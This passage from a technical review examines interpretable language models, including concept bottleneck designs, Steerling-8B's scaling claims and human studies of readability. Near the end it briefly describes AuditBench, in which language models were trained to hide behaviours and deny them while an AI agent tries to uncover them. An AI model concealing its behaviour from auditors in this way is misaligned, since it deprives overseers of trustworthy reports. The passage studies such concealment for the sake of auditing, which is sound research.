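2. The output depends on the input only through the concepts.
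3. The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

Making a model predict from named concepts through a simple formula can lose information. The concepts may leave out something relevant to the answer, and the formula may not use everything the concepts contain. Suppose a model has to recognise apples from only the concepts "round" and "small". If texture also matters, the model will make mistakes that an unrestricted one would avoid.

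Barbiero and colleagues add a residual channel, an unlabeled path that supplies what the concepts miss. The channel has to be isolated, meaning that the readable part learns exactly as it would alone and the residual learns only to correct its errors. The residual may also have to be consistent, so that changing a concept changes the output by the same amount whether the residual is on or off. The complete model can then be as accurate as an opaque one, and the readable part can always be used alone. They conclude that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design", and report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones.

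This conclusion is about the accuracy of the complete model. If the concepts alone gave 80% accuracy and the residual raised it to 95%, the model could match an opaque one in accuracy, but the concepts would not explain the extra 15 points. There would still be a trade-off between accuracy and the share of predictions that a reader can explain. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the model relies on the residual.

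### Concept layers and leakage

The usual way to make a model predict through concepts is to insert a concept layer, which scores the input on each named concept. The prediction is a weighted sum of these scores. For example, a restaurant review might score 0.9 for "good food", with a weight of 2, and 0.6 for "overpriced", with a weight of −1.5. The total is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the model predicts that the review is positive. A reader can see how much each concept contributed, and can set the "overpriced" score to zero to find out what the model would predict without it.

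Training such a model requires labels for both the final answer and the concepts. The loss has one term for wrong answers and another for concept scores that don't match their labels.

The scores can still carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a layer gives "mentions food" a score of 0.90 in happy reviews and 0.95 in unhappy ones. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but a final layer with a large enough weight can use the difference to separate the two groups. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to mentions of food. Leakage allows a concept model to match an opaque model's accuracy without relying on the concepts as named.

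### Classifying text with CB-LLM

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added concept layers to existing language models. They call the result CB-LLM. For classification, they built it as follows:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. Score every training text for every concept by the similarity of their dense embeddings.
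3. Correct the scores. If a concept belongs to a different class from the text, or its score is negative, set the score to zero.
4. Train the language model and the concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Train a final layer, with most of its weights at or near zero, to predict the class from the concepts.

The table compares the accuracy of CB-LLM with that of RoBERTa, the language model it was built on, after ordinary fine-tuning:

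| Data set | Concepts | CB-LLM without step 3 | CB-LLM with step 3 | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, adding the concept layer reduces accuracy very little. But the correction uses the true class label, which changes what the concepts mean. If a positive review complains about high prices, step 3 sets its target score for "overpriced" to zero, so the layer learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". The corrected scores also reveal the class, because only concepts belonging to the true class can score above zero.

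Crowd workers rated how well the concept names fit the texts with the highest scores, and the average was 4.1 out of 5. A concept that passes this test can still be scored wrongly on less obvious texts. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked concept detection across whole test sets. They used the F1 score, which is 100 if the layer finds every instance of a concept and makes no false detections. CB-LLM scored between 25 and 69. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CB-LLM, because the researchers had to turn its numerical scores into yes/no answers, and another language model supplied the correct answers.

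Their own method, CT-CBM, uses the residual to decide how many concepts a classifier needs. It trains one version with the concepts alone and another with a residual channel, and adds concepts until the first version performs nearly as well as the second. It then discards the residual. These are the results with BERT:

| Data set | Ordinary BERT | CB-LLM accuracy | CB-LLM concept F1 | CT-CBM accuracy | CT-CBM concept F1 | CT-CBM concepts |
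|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.0% | 56.0 | 90.6% | 74.5 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.3% | 56.0 | 99.5% | 92.9 | 18 |
| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 95.6% | 95.1% | 47.7 | 96.1% | 80.2 | 13 |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7% | 57.9% | 29.2 | 56.7% | 62.3 | 15 |
| Movie Genre | 91.7% | 91.4% | 29.8 | 92.7% | 84.5 | 14 |

On Movie Genre, CB-LLM was almost as accurate as BERT even though its concept F1 was only 29.8, which we would expect if its concept scores leak information about the answer. CT-CBM detected concepts much more reliably and used only 12 to 18 of them, few enough for a person to read. However, it lost six points on Medical Abstracts, so a short list of concepts isn't enough to avoid a loss on every task.

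CT-CBM also starts from a classifier already fine-tuned for the task. The experiments with two or three entries of BERT showed that the final vector of such a classifier encodes the answer very compactly, so good accuracy with a dozen concepts is weaker evidence than the improvement in concept detection.

### Generating text needs an unlabeled part

A model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a classifier chooses among only a few answers. No short list of concepts determines the next token, so for text generation, Sun and colleagues put a layer of unlabeled neurons beside the concept layer in Llama 3 8B.

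The model can rely on its unlabeled neurons instead of the named concepts. If those neurons contain the topic of the text, the concept called "sports" is redundant, and changing it has little effect. Sun and colleagues addressed this with adversarial training, in which they trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unlabeled neurons while training the neurons to make those predictions less accurate.

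To test the result, they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, let the model write, and had another classifier check whether the text matched the chosen concept. They also measured the perplexity of the text under ordinary Llama 3 (lower is better):

| Data set | Concepts | Successful steering | Without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 |
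|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Without adversarial training, steering on SST2 was barely better than the 50% expected by chance, so the named concepts had little influence on the text. Steering worked well with adversarial training, but the generated text then had higher perplexity than the ordinary model's on three of the four data sets, and nearly double on Yelp. Sun and colleagues consider these differences harmless because garbled text can have a perplexity of around 500. However, perplexity here measures the fluency of the model's own writing, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts real text.

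These models also have at most 14 concepts, which are the labels of the data set. The unlabeled neurons must supply almost everything else in a sentence.

### How Steerling-8B works

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, the largest attempt to give a general-purpose language model named concepts. Guide Labs develops interpretable models and has built a product around this one, so it benefits commercially if interpretability reduces performance little or not at all. Its team ran the scaling study and the benchmark comparison. Barbiero, who argues independently that the trade-off between interpretability and performance is avoidable, gave feedback on the paper.

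To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. The company then grouped similar tags, named the groups and removed duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. People rated a sample of the names. A smaller model then labeled the training data of more than a trillion tokens, recording which concepts occur in each passage but not where in the passage they occur.

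Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its hidden states have 4,096 entries. After the last transformer layer, the model splits the hidden state h into three parts:

- The named part is the sum of the directions of the 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by its activation, a number between 0 and 1.
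- The unnamed part is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts, three times as many, which the model learns without labels.
- The residual is whatever remains: h − named part − unnamed part.

Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector w_y, and the model's score for that token is

score of y = (named part · w_y) + (unnamed part · w_y) + (residual · w_y)

The first two terms break down further into one contribution per concept. For example, if "football" has an activation of 0.9 and the dot product of its direction with the vector for "goal" is 2, the concept adds 1.8 to the score for "goal". The finished model has about 33 times as many concepts as its hidden state has entries, but at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any token. A complete account of one token would therefore include up to 160 concepts and a residual.

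Several parts of training push the model to use the concepts. One loss term trains the named concepts' activations to match the labels. Another trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and a third penalizes overlap in the information the two groups carry. Training also switches off the residual at random, so the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

To limit leakage, the training replaces some of the model's own concept activations with the correct labels, which contain no hidden information. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completely phasing out this replacement during pretraining, the main stage of training, did not affect capability. But it lowered the rating of how well concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, as scored by a language model. This supports Rudin's argument on a small scale, since the two models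 were about equally capable and one was easier to interpret.

### What the additive formula explains

The formula for the output scores is exact because the residual is defined as the difference between the hidden state and the other two parts. This exactness guarantees little, since the three parts would add up to the hidden state even if every concept had a random direction. The formula explains more when the residual is small and the names are accurate.

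Guide Labs measures the first of these with "concept contribution", which was 0.876 after mid-training, a second stage of training on a smaller body of text. For each prediction, it is

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the score, ignoring its sign. This figure is easy to misread as the share of a prediction that named concepts explain. It counts the unnamed concepts too, and doesn't show how the total divides between the two groups. Large contributions can also cancel. If the named part contributes +5, the unnamed part −5 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the whole of the final score comes from the residual.

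The match with the labels is also hard to judge from the reported loss of 0.002. This loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of them, a layer that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.003.

Some of the named concepts' directions must overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions cannot hold 33,732 directions all at right angles, and by the bound on overlaps given earlier, some pair must overlap by at least 0.015. To save memory, the model builds all 101,196 directions for the unnamed concepts from 256 directions, so some pair of these must overlap by at least 0.062. These minimum overlaps are small, but strengthening one concept can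 strengthen others slightly.

Barbiero and colleagues tested how far the model depends on its named concepts by measuring how the hidden state responds to small changes in the input. The 500 or so most active concepts, 1.5% of the list, captured almost all of this response, though that is still far more concepts than a person could easily inspect. The test has a weakness, because every concept activation is calculated from the hidden state. If the hidden state responds in 500 directions or fewer, almost any 500 different measurements of it would capture the response, not just the named concepts. A comparison with random measurements would show whether the named concepts do better.

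Steering is a more direct test of whether concepts affect the output. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden states and used a language model to score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than mentioning it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts, the less frequent ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Mid-training, which included training the model to respond to steering, raised the scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for quality.

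All of this concerns only the step from the final hidden state to the output. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. To find out why "football" was active, a researcher would have to study 32 layers of an ordinary transformer.

### The scaling study

The central claim of the paper is that adding concepts has a small, fixed cost that does not grow as models get larger. Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to test this: autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. For every family they chose four budgets of computation. At each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, with the smaller ones reading more text, and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then fitted a power law to the four results:

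loss = constant × compute^exponent

They also fitted a second formula, in which the loss approaches a floor that no amount of computation can remove. The table shows the exponents from the first formula and the floors from the second:

| Family | Loss exponent | Floor | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
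| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 13% with an exponent of −0.060 and by 15% with an exponent of −0.070. The models with concepts therefore appear to improve faster than the others, so any disadvantage from using concepts should shrink with more computation.

Madsen and colleagues give a good reason not to take this literally. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept module makes up a much larger share of a small model. It holds about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, and would hold less than 1% in the largest modern models. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, and part of the apparent improvement in larger ones comes from the module's smaller share. This falling share is a real advantage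 of the design if the list stays fixed, but Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions of concepts.

The fitted floors are also implausible. They should mostly reflect how unpredictable text is, and adding a concept module doesn't make text more predictable. The wide intervals suggest that the small models don't provide enough data to locate the floors.

Steerling-8B provides a test of these formulas. The simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 and the formula with a floor predicted 2.61, while the actual loss was 2.72. The second prediction was reasonably close, but the first was much too low. The exponents that seem to show no growing penalty come from the same kind of curve as the first prediction.

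The small models in the comparison were trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. Models with and without concepts have similar budgets only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 245 times the largest of these budgets. Madsen and colleagues report no matching 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without concepts. Comparing Steerling-8B with such a model would be the most direct test of the claim at that size.

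Three members of the same team called interpretability a "fixed tax" in an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). They trained both kinds of model at three sizes with identical transformers, and the two kinds had nearly the same average scores on five benchmarks. This result agrees with the later study, but the formula in the post has no residual channel, which the 2026 experiments suggest matters a great deal.

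Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They kept the residual, partly because they were unsure how this drop in performance would compound in larger models.

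The claim of a fixed drop in performance therefore applies to models with a residual channel. For a model that has to predict entirely through its concepts, the drop was large at the one size tested, and it is unknown whether it grows with size. Steerling-8B's residual contributes relatively little to the output scores, but removing it could still change the model's predictions, because small differences in scores can decide which token ranks first.

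Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. In the small models, all four of their measures improved as compute increased, including the match between concepts and names. The results for Steerling-8B are more mixed. Their measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts, where lower is better, was 1.91 after pretraining, 1.55 after mid-training and 2.86 after instruction tuning, the final stage, in which the model learns to follow requests. The match between concepts and names rose only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.81 out of 5.

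### Steerling-8B compared with other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all of which used between 2 and 16 times as much computation for training. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six afterwards:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
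| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the other models, close to the company's description of "within approximately 10%". After tuning, the gap is 26%. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so even the best of them is well behind current systems.

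We can't tell from these scores how much the concepts hurt performance, because Steerling-8B was trained with less computation than its competitors, which would have lowered its scores anyway. Guide Labs also found that it had trained the model for too long on passages with most of the words hidden, and had included too little mathematics and code, which made up only slightly over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Correcting these problems during mid-training raised the model's score on school mathematics from 14% to 44%. The comparison shows that a model of this size with a concept module can be useful, and that it can beat some older models trained with more computation.

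### Word senses and sparse weights

Two other designs are also trained to be readable, but neither starts with a list of named concepts. John Hewitt and colleagues introduced one of them, the Backpack language model, in 2023. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed sense vectors, the same basic structure as in iBERT. Because a sense vector always pushes the output in the same direction, researchers can inspect it once, and an edit to it applies in every context. Hewitt and colleagues used this property to reduce gender bias in the model's predictions about professions.

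A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary transformer with 124 million, so it needed about 37% more parameters. That is a modest increase, but both models are tiny by current standards. As in iBERT, the senses have no names, and an opaque transformer computes their weights.

In 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Unlike a concept layer at the end of a model, this makes the calculation itself easier to follow. For example, the researchers traced how a model closes quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the place where the text ends.

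On simple tasks like this one, the part of the model that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. Making the weights sparser, which leaves fewer connections between neurons, made the model easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger by adding neurons improved the tradeoff between readability and capability.

Gao's team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, far more than the other designs need. The team had not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling-8B is much larger and needs much less computation for its ability, but its concepts explain only the last step of its calculation.

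## Studies of human readers

Researchers extract interpretable coordinates from language models, or build them in, because they expect this to help people understand the models better. Testing this requires experiments on people, which measure at least three abilities: naming a coordinate by recognising what the words or texts that score highly on it have in common, predicting what the model will do with a given input, and doing a task, such as catching the model's mistakes, better with an explanation than without one.

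People who understand what a feature represents can't always predict what the model will do. For example, someone may see that a feature tracks mentions of money and still be unable to predict whether the model will treat an email as spam, because that also depends on other features. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), a study of text classifiers, therefore tested the two abilities in separate experiments. In one, 42 people judged whether concepts made sense, and in the other, 24 people predicted the classifier's output.

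### Spotting the outsider

The usual test of whether a coordinate can be named is word intrusion, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for programs that sort words into topics. A researcher takes the words with the highest values on one coordinate, mixes in a word with a low value, and asks a reader to find the outsider. One question in *SEMIE* (2021) consists of "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki" and "kia". The outsider is "crumbled", but a reader who doesn't know that the Spectra is a Kia model might hesitate. If the top words have nothing in common, readers can only guess, and with five words they will be right 20% of the time.

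Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used this test to compare dense and sparse word vectors. They trained a type of sparse autoencoder to rewrite 300-entry GloVe and Word2Vec vectors as sparse vectors with 1,000 entries. They also tested SPOWV, an older sparse method, at the same length. For each set of vectors, crowd workers answered questions about 300 coordinates, with three workers per question and the majority choice counting as the answer:

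| Vectors | Entries | Correct, from GloVe | Correct, from Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 300 | 23% | 26% |
| SPOWV | 1,000 | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 68% | 75% |

The workers did little better than guessing on the dense vectors. Yet all three chose the same word on about a fifth of those questions, whereas independent guesses would agree only 4% of the time. They may often have seen a pattern in the words unrelated to the coordinate.

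SPOWV's scores show that a long, sparse vector isn't automatically readable. The comparison favors SPINE somewhat, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic measure of how well the top words fit together, while SPOWV's recommended settings came from a word-similarity test. SPINE's vectors also beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks and the original Word2Vec vectors on three of seven.

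More coordinates made the vectors easier to read. Readability got worse with 500 coordinates and improved with 2,000 or more, but performance on the tasks fell severely at 2,000 or more. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compared SPINE at 1,000 coordinates with another method at 4,708, and readers spotted the intruding word about equally often. Word intrusion shows the reader one coordinate at a time, so it can't measure the effort of looking through thousands of them.

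The test also doesn't require a coordinate to have a name. Templeton ran it with and without each coordinate's label as a hint, and the hint significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that names help people, although a label that helps a reader spot an outsider can still mislead in other cases, as "shall" did for the film-review classifier.

### The same test on sparse autoencoders

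Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced the words with short texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. Each question had four texts that activated a feature and one that activated only other features, with the relevant tokens highlighted. The researchers answered the questions themselves and picked the odd one out 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. These results may not carry over to other readers, since the researchers presumably know what such features tend to look like.

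Accuracy rose to 78% on texts that activated the features most strongly. SPINE's questions used only the top four words for each coordinate, so its scores probably overstate how readable the coordinates are at ordinary values.

Paulo and Belrose consider a feature interpretable if people can tell which texts activate it, even if nobody can put its meaning into words. This is a reasonable definition of recognition, but a reader who wants to check or report a claim about a model needs a description in words. Earlier, they tried replacing a model's feature activations with ones predicted from written explanations, to see whether the model would still work. The results were mostly negative, so even explanations that sound right may leave out much of what the model uses.

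*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested written explanations more directly. Three people read an explanation of each feature and chose which of two similar texts activated it. On average, they were right for 43.67 of 50 features, or 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. They were predicting only when a feature would be active, which is very different from predicting what the model would write.

### Human ratings of a concept library

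A language model named the concepts used by Steerling-8B. It could have given fluent names to groups of text with no real meaning in common, so Madsen and colleagues had people check a sample of the names.

For each concept, they listed the words that occur unusually often in passages with that concept. They ranked words by lift, which is a word's frequency in those passages divided by its frequency in all passages. For example, if "goalkeeper" makes up 0.5% of the words in passages about football and 0.001% of the words in all passages, its lift is 500.

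In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts, chosen to cover different subjects. They suggested a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. In 55% of responses, people found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. Agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. Differences between concepts thus accounted for about 43% of the variation in the ratings, and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise.

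In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The library's own name, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| A person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |
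| A deliberately generic phrase (8 ratings only) | 1.62 |

The raters clearly distinguished the right names from similar wrong ones, so they weren't approving just anything plausible. The machine-written names beat the human ones, which is less surprising because the language model had seen 50 to 100 descriptive tags for each concept, while people had seen only the word list. The advantage was larger for coherent word lists than for incoherent ones, which suggests that the model was naming real patterns.

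The 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say the study doesn't validate every concept. Some concepts also need expert knowledge that the raters may have lacked. More importantly, the word lists came from labeled training passages, not from what activates each concept inside Steerling-8B. The study therefore supports the names in the library but doesn't show that the model's activations match them. To test that match, Madsen and colleagues use ratings by another language model. They argue that the human study justifies this, but the study compared names with each other and didn't check the language model's ratings against people's.

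### Two visible features or eight

Studies of naming can't show whether a short list of features helps people use a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Their model was a simple formula for apartment prices in New York, not a language model.

Some participants saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's formula with its weights, and half saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

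People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, which is good evidence that a short, clear list of features helps people predict what a model will do. But they didn't make better use of the model. It was more accurate than people on typical apartments, so participants would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its formula.

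Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, which was far too much. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this estimate than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

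The likely reason is information overload. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers also went back to the first two experiments and found, in a comparison they hadn't planned, that people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting both the model's output and the actual prices. This suggests that a long list of readable features can be worse for some purposes than no list.

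*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) looked at a different task, in which people used explanations to decide which of two models was more accurate. It found no evidence that the number of features in the explanation made a difference.

### Longer explanations and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Like the apartment experiments, theirs did not involve language models. Participants read rules for choosing food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. A rule might be "if it is sunny and the alien is calm or nodding, give it grains". Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation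 right or wrong.

The researchers varied the length of the rules and the number of concepts that combined several conditions. They could define "relaxed" as "calm or nodding" and use that word in the rules, or write out "calm or nodding" each time. Each extra line of rules added about one second to response time, while each extra concept added about six. The effect of concepts was statistically clear in both settings, and the effect of length in only one.

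Naming the concepts made people slower, by about 8 seconds in the food setting and 13 in the medical one. This may be because participants had to look up each name's definition elsewhere in the rules. The result suggests that unfamiliar labels, such as those for narrow features in a sparse autoencoder, could take readers more time than they save. It may not apply to names readers already understand, such as "plural".

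None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations took longer without causing more errors. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, leaving 367 of the 900 recruited. Less able or less careful readers might well have made more mistakes with the longer rules.

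The longest explanation had only ten lines, compared with an average of 449 shared questions in one of the interpretable text embeddings. The explanations in both studies also described the rules or formula exactly, whereas descriptions of a language model's features can be incomplete or wrong. The experiments did not test this added difficulty for readers.

### Predicting a search model's rankings

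*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) tested whether people could use sparse features to predict the behavior of a language model built for search. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on SimLM, which represents each passage and query as a dense vector of 768 entries. The autoencoder had 24,576 features, and a second language model described each one based on the passages that activated it most.

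In the first task, six graduate students in machine learning, none of whom wrote the paper, read descriptions of a passage's active features and had to pick that passage out of ten. They were right for 94.3% of 600 passages, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the other nine passages were drawn at random from a collection of 8.8 million, so most were probably about a different topic. If the descriptions mention income in the 1960s, a reader hardly needs precise features to find the right passage. The test shows that the descriptions convey a passage's topic, but not that they capture the finer differences that search depends on.

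In the second task, the students saw a query and two passages, with the active features of each and their strengths, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Park and colleagues conclude that the descriptions help people predict the model. But they report no results for people who saw only the query and passages, and anyone who can tell which passage answers a query should often predict the ranking correctly without the features.

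This objection is less serious because the experiment included pairs in which SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage above the correct one. A student who judged only by relevance would have answered these pairs incorrectly, but the students were right 92% of the time, which suggests that the features helped. It is less clear that the features' meanings helped. Whenever the query and a passage shared a feature, both had the same description, so students could have counted matches and compared strengths without understanding the descriptions. Replacing the descriptions with arbitrary codes would test this.

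The features also reproduce SimLM's embeddings imperfectly. When Park and colleagues searched with vectors rebuilt from an average of 32 active features, the retrieval score fell to 80% of the original. With 128 active features, it was 90%.

They give an example of how the features could help with debugging. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and missed one explaining that viruses need a living host. The query and the wrong passage shared a feature for the immune system. The right passage had a feature for viruses needing host cells, which the query lacked. The diagnosis is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether such diagnoses help people find or fix errors faster.

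### When a count or a model stands in for the reader

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many studies use a substitute, such as cognitive load, the count used for question-based embeddings. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that such a count is a rough guide at best, because readers took about six times as long with a new concept as with an extra line.

Other studies use a language model as the judge. Park and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to find the one passage in ten that didn't belong. It was right 86% of the time for sparse features and 46% for the original entries of the dense vectors. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 improved faithfulness, as measured by retrieval, but lowered the judge's accuracy on sparse features to 76%.

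Some evidence supports using a model as the judge. Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same kind of test they had taken themselves, and its scores for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. People generally scored a little higher than the model, so the model wasn't finding patterns that people couldn't see. But the choice of model matters, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

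This evidence covers only the ability to recognise a feature. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) goes further by using a language model to simulate people's decisions. Qwen3-14B judges whether another model is toxic, with and without descriptions of that model's one to five most important sparse features. In the apartment experiments, people overlooked an obvious oddity when they had too much to read. A language model may not make the same mistake, which is a reason for caution about the simulation.

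In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent works alone to try to discover hidden behaviors in 56 language models, using different sets of tools. Researchers trained the models to have these behaviors, and in many cases not to admit to them. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it prompt the model and read the replies. Some tools that worked well in isolation did not help the agent.

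The table shows which ability each of the main studies measured and who did the judging:

| Study | Ability | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Naming | Crowd workers | 68–75% for sparse vectors, 23–26% for dense |
| Paulo and Belrose | Naming | The researchers | 65% |
| Madsen and colleagues | Naming | 17 participants across two phases, possibly overlapping | Names rated 3.98 out of 5 |
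| Park and colleagues, outsider test | Naming | GPT-4.1 mini | 86% for sparse features, 46% for dense entries |
| Park and colleagues, ranking test | Predicting | Six students | 90–94% |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Predicting | Crowd workers | Best with a clear two-feature formula |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Doing a task | Crowd workers | No better with the clear formula, and worse at correcting a large mistake |
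| *AuditBench* | Doing a task | AI agent | Best with tools that don't look inside the model |

None of these studies compares people who debug or audit a language model using sparse features with people who do the same work without them. *AuditBench* comes closest, but its result applies to one agent and to internal tools in general. If AI agents take over most auditing, the agents' results will matter more than how many coordinates a person can read, but people would still need to be able to check what the agents report.
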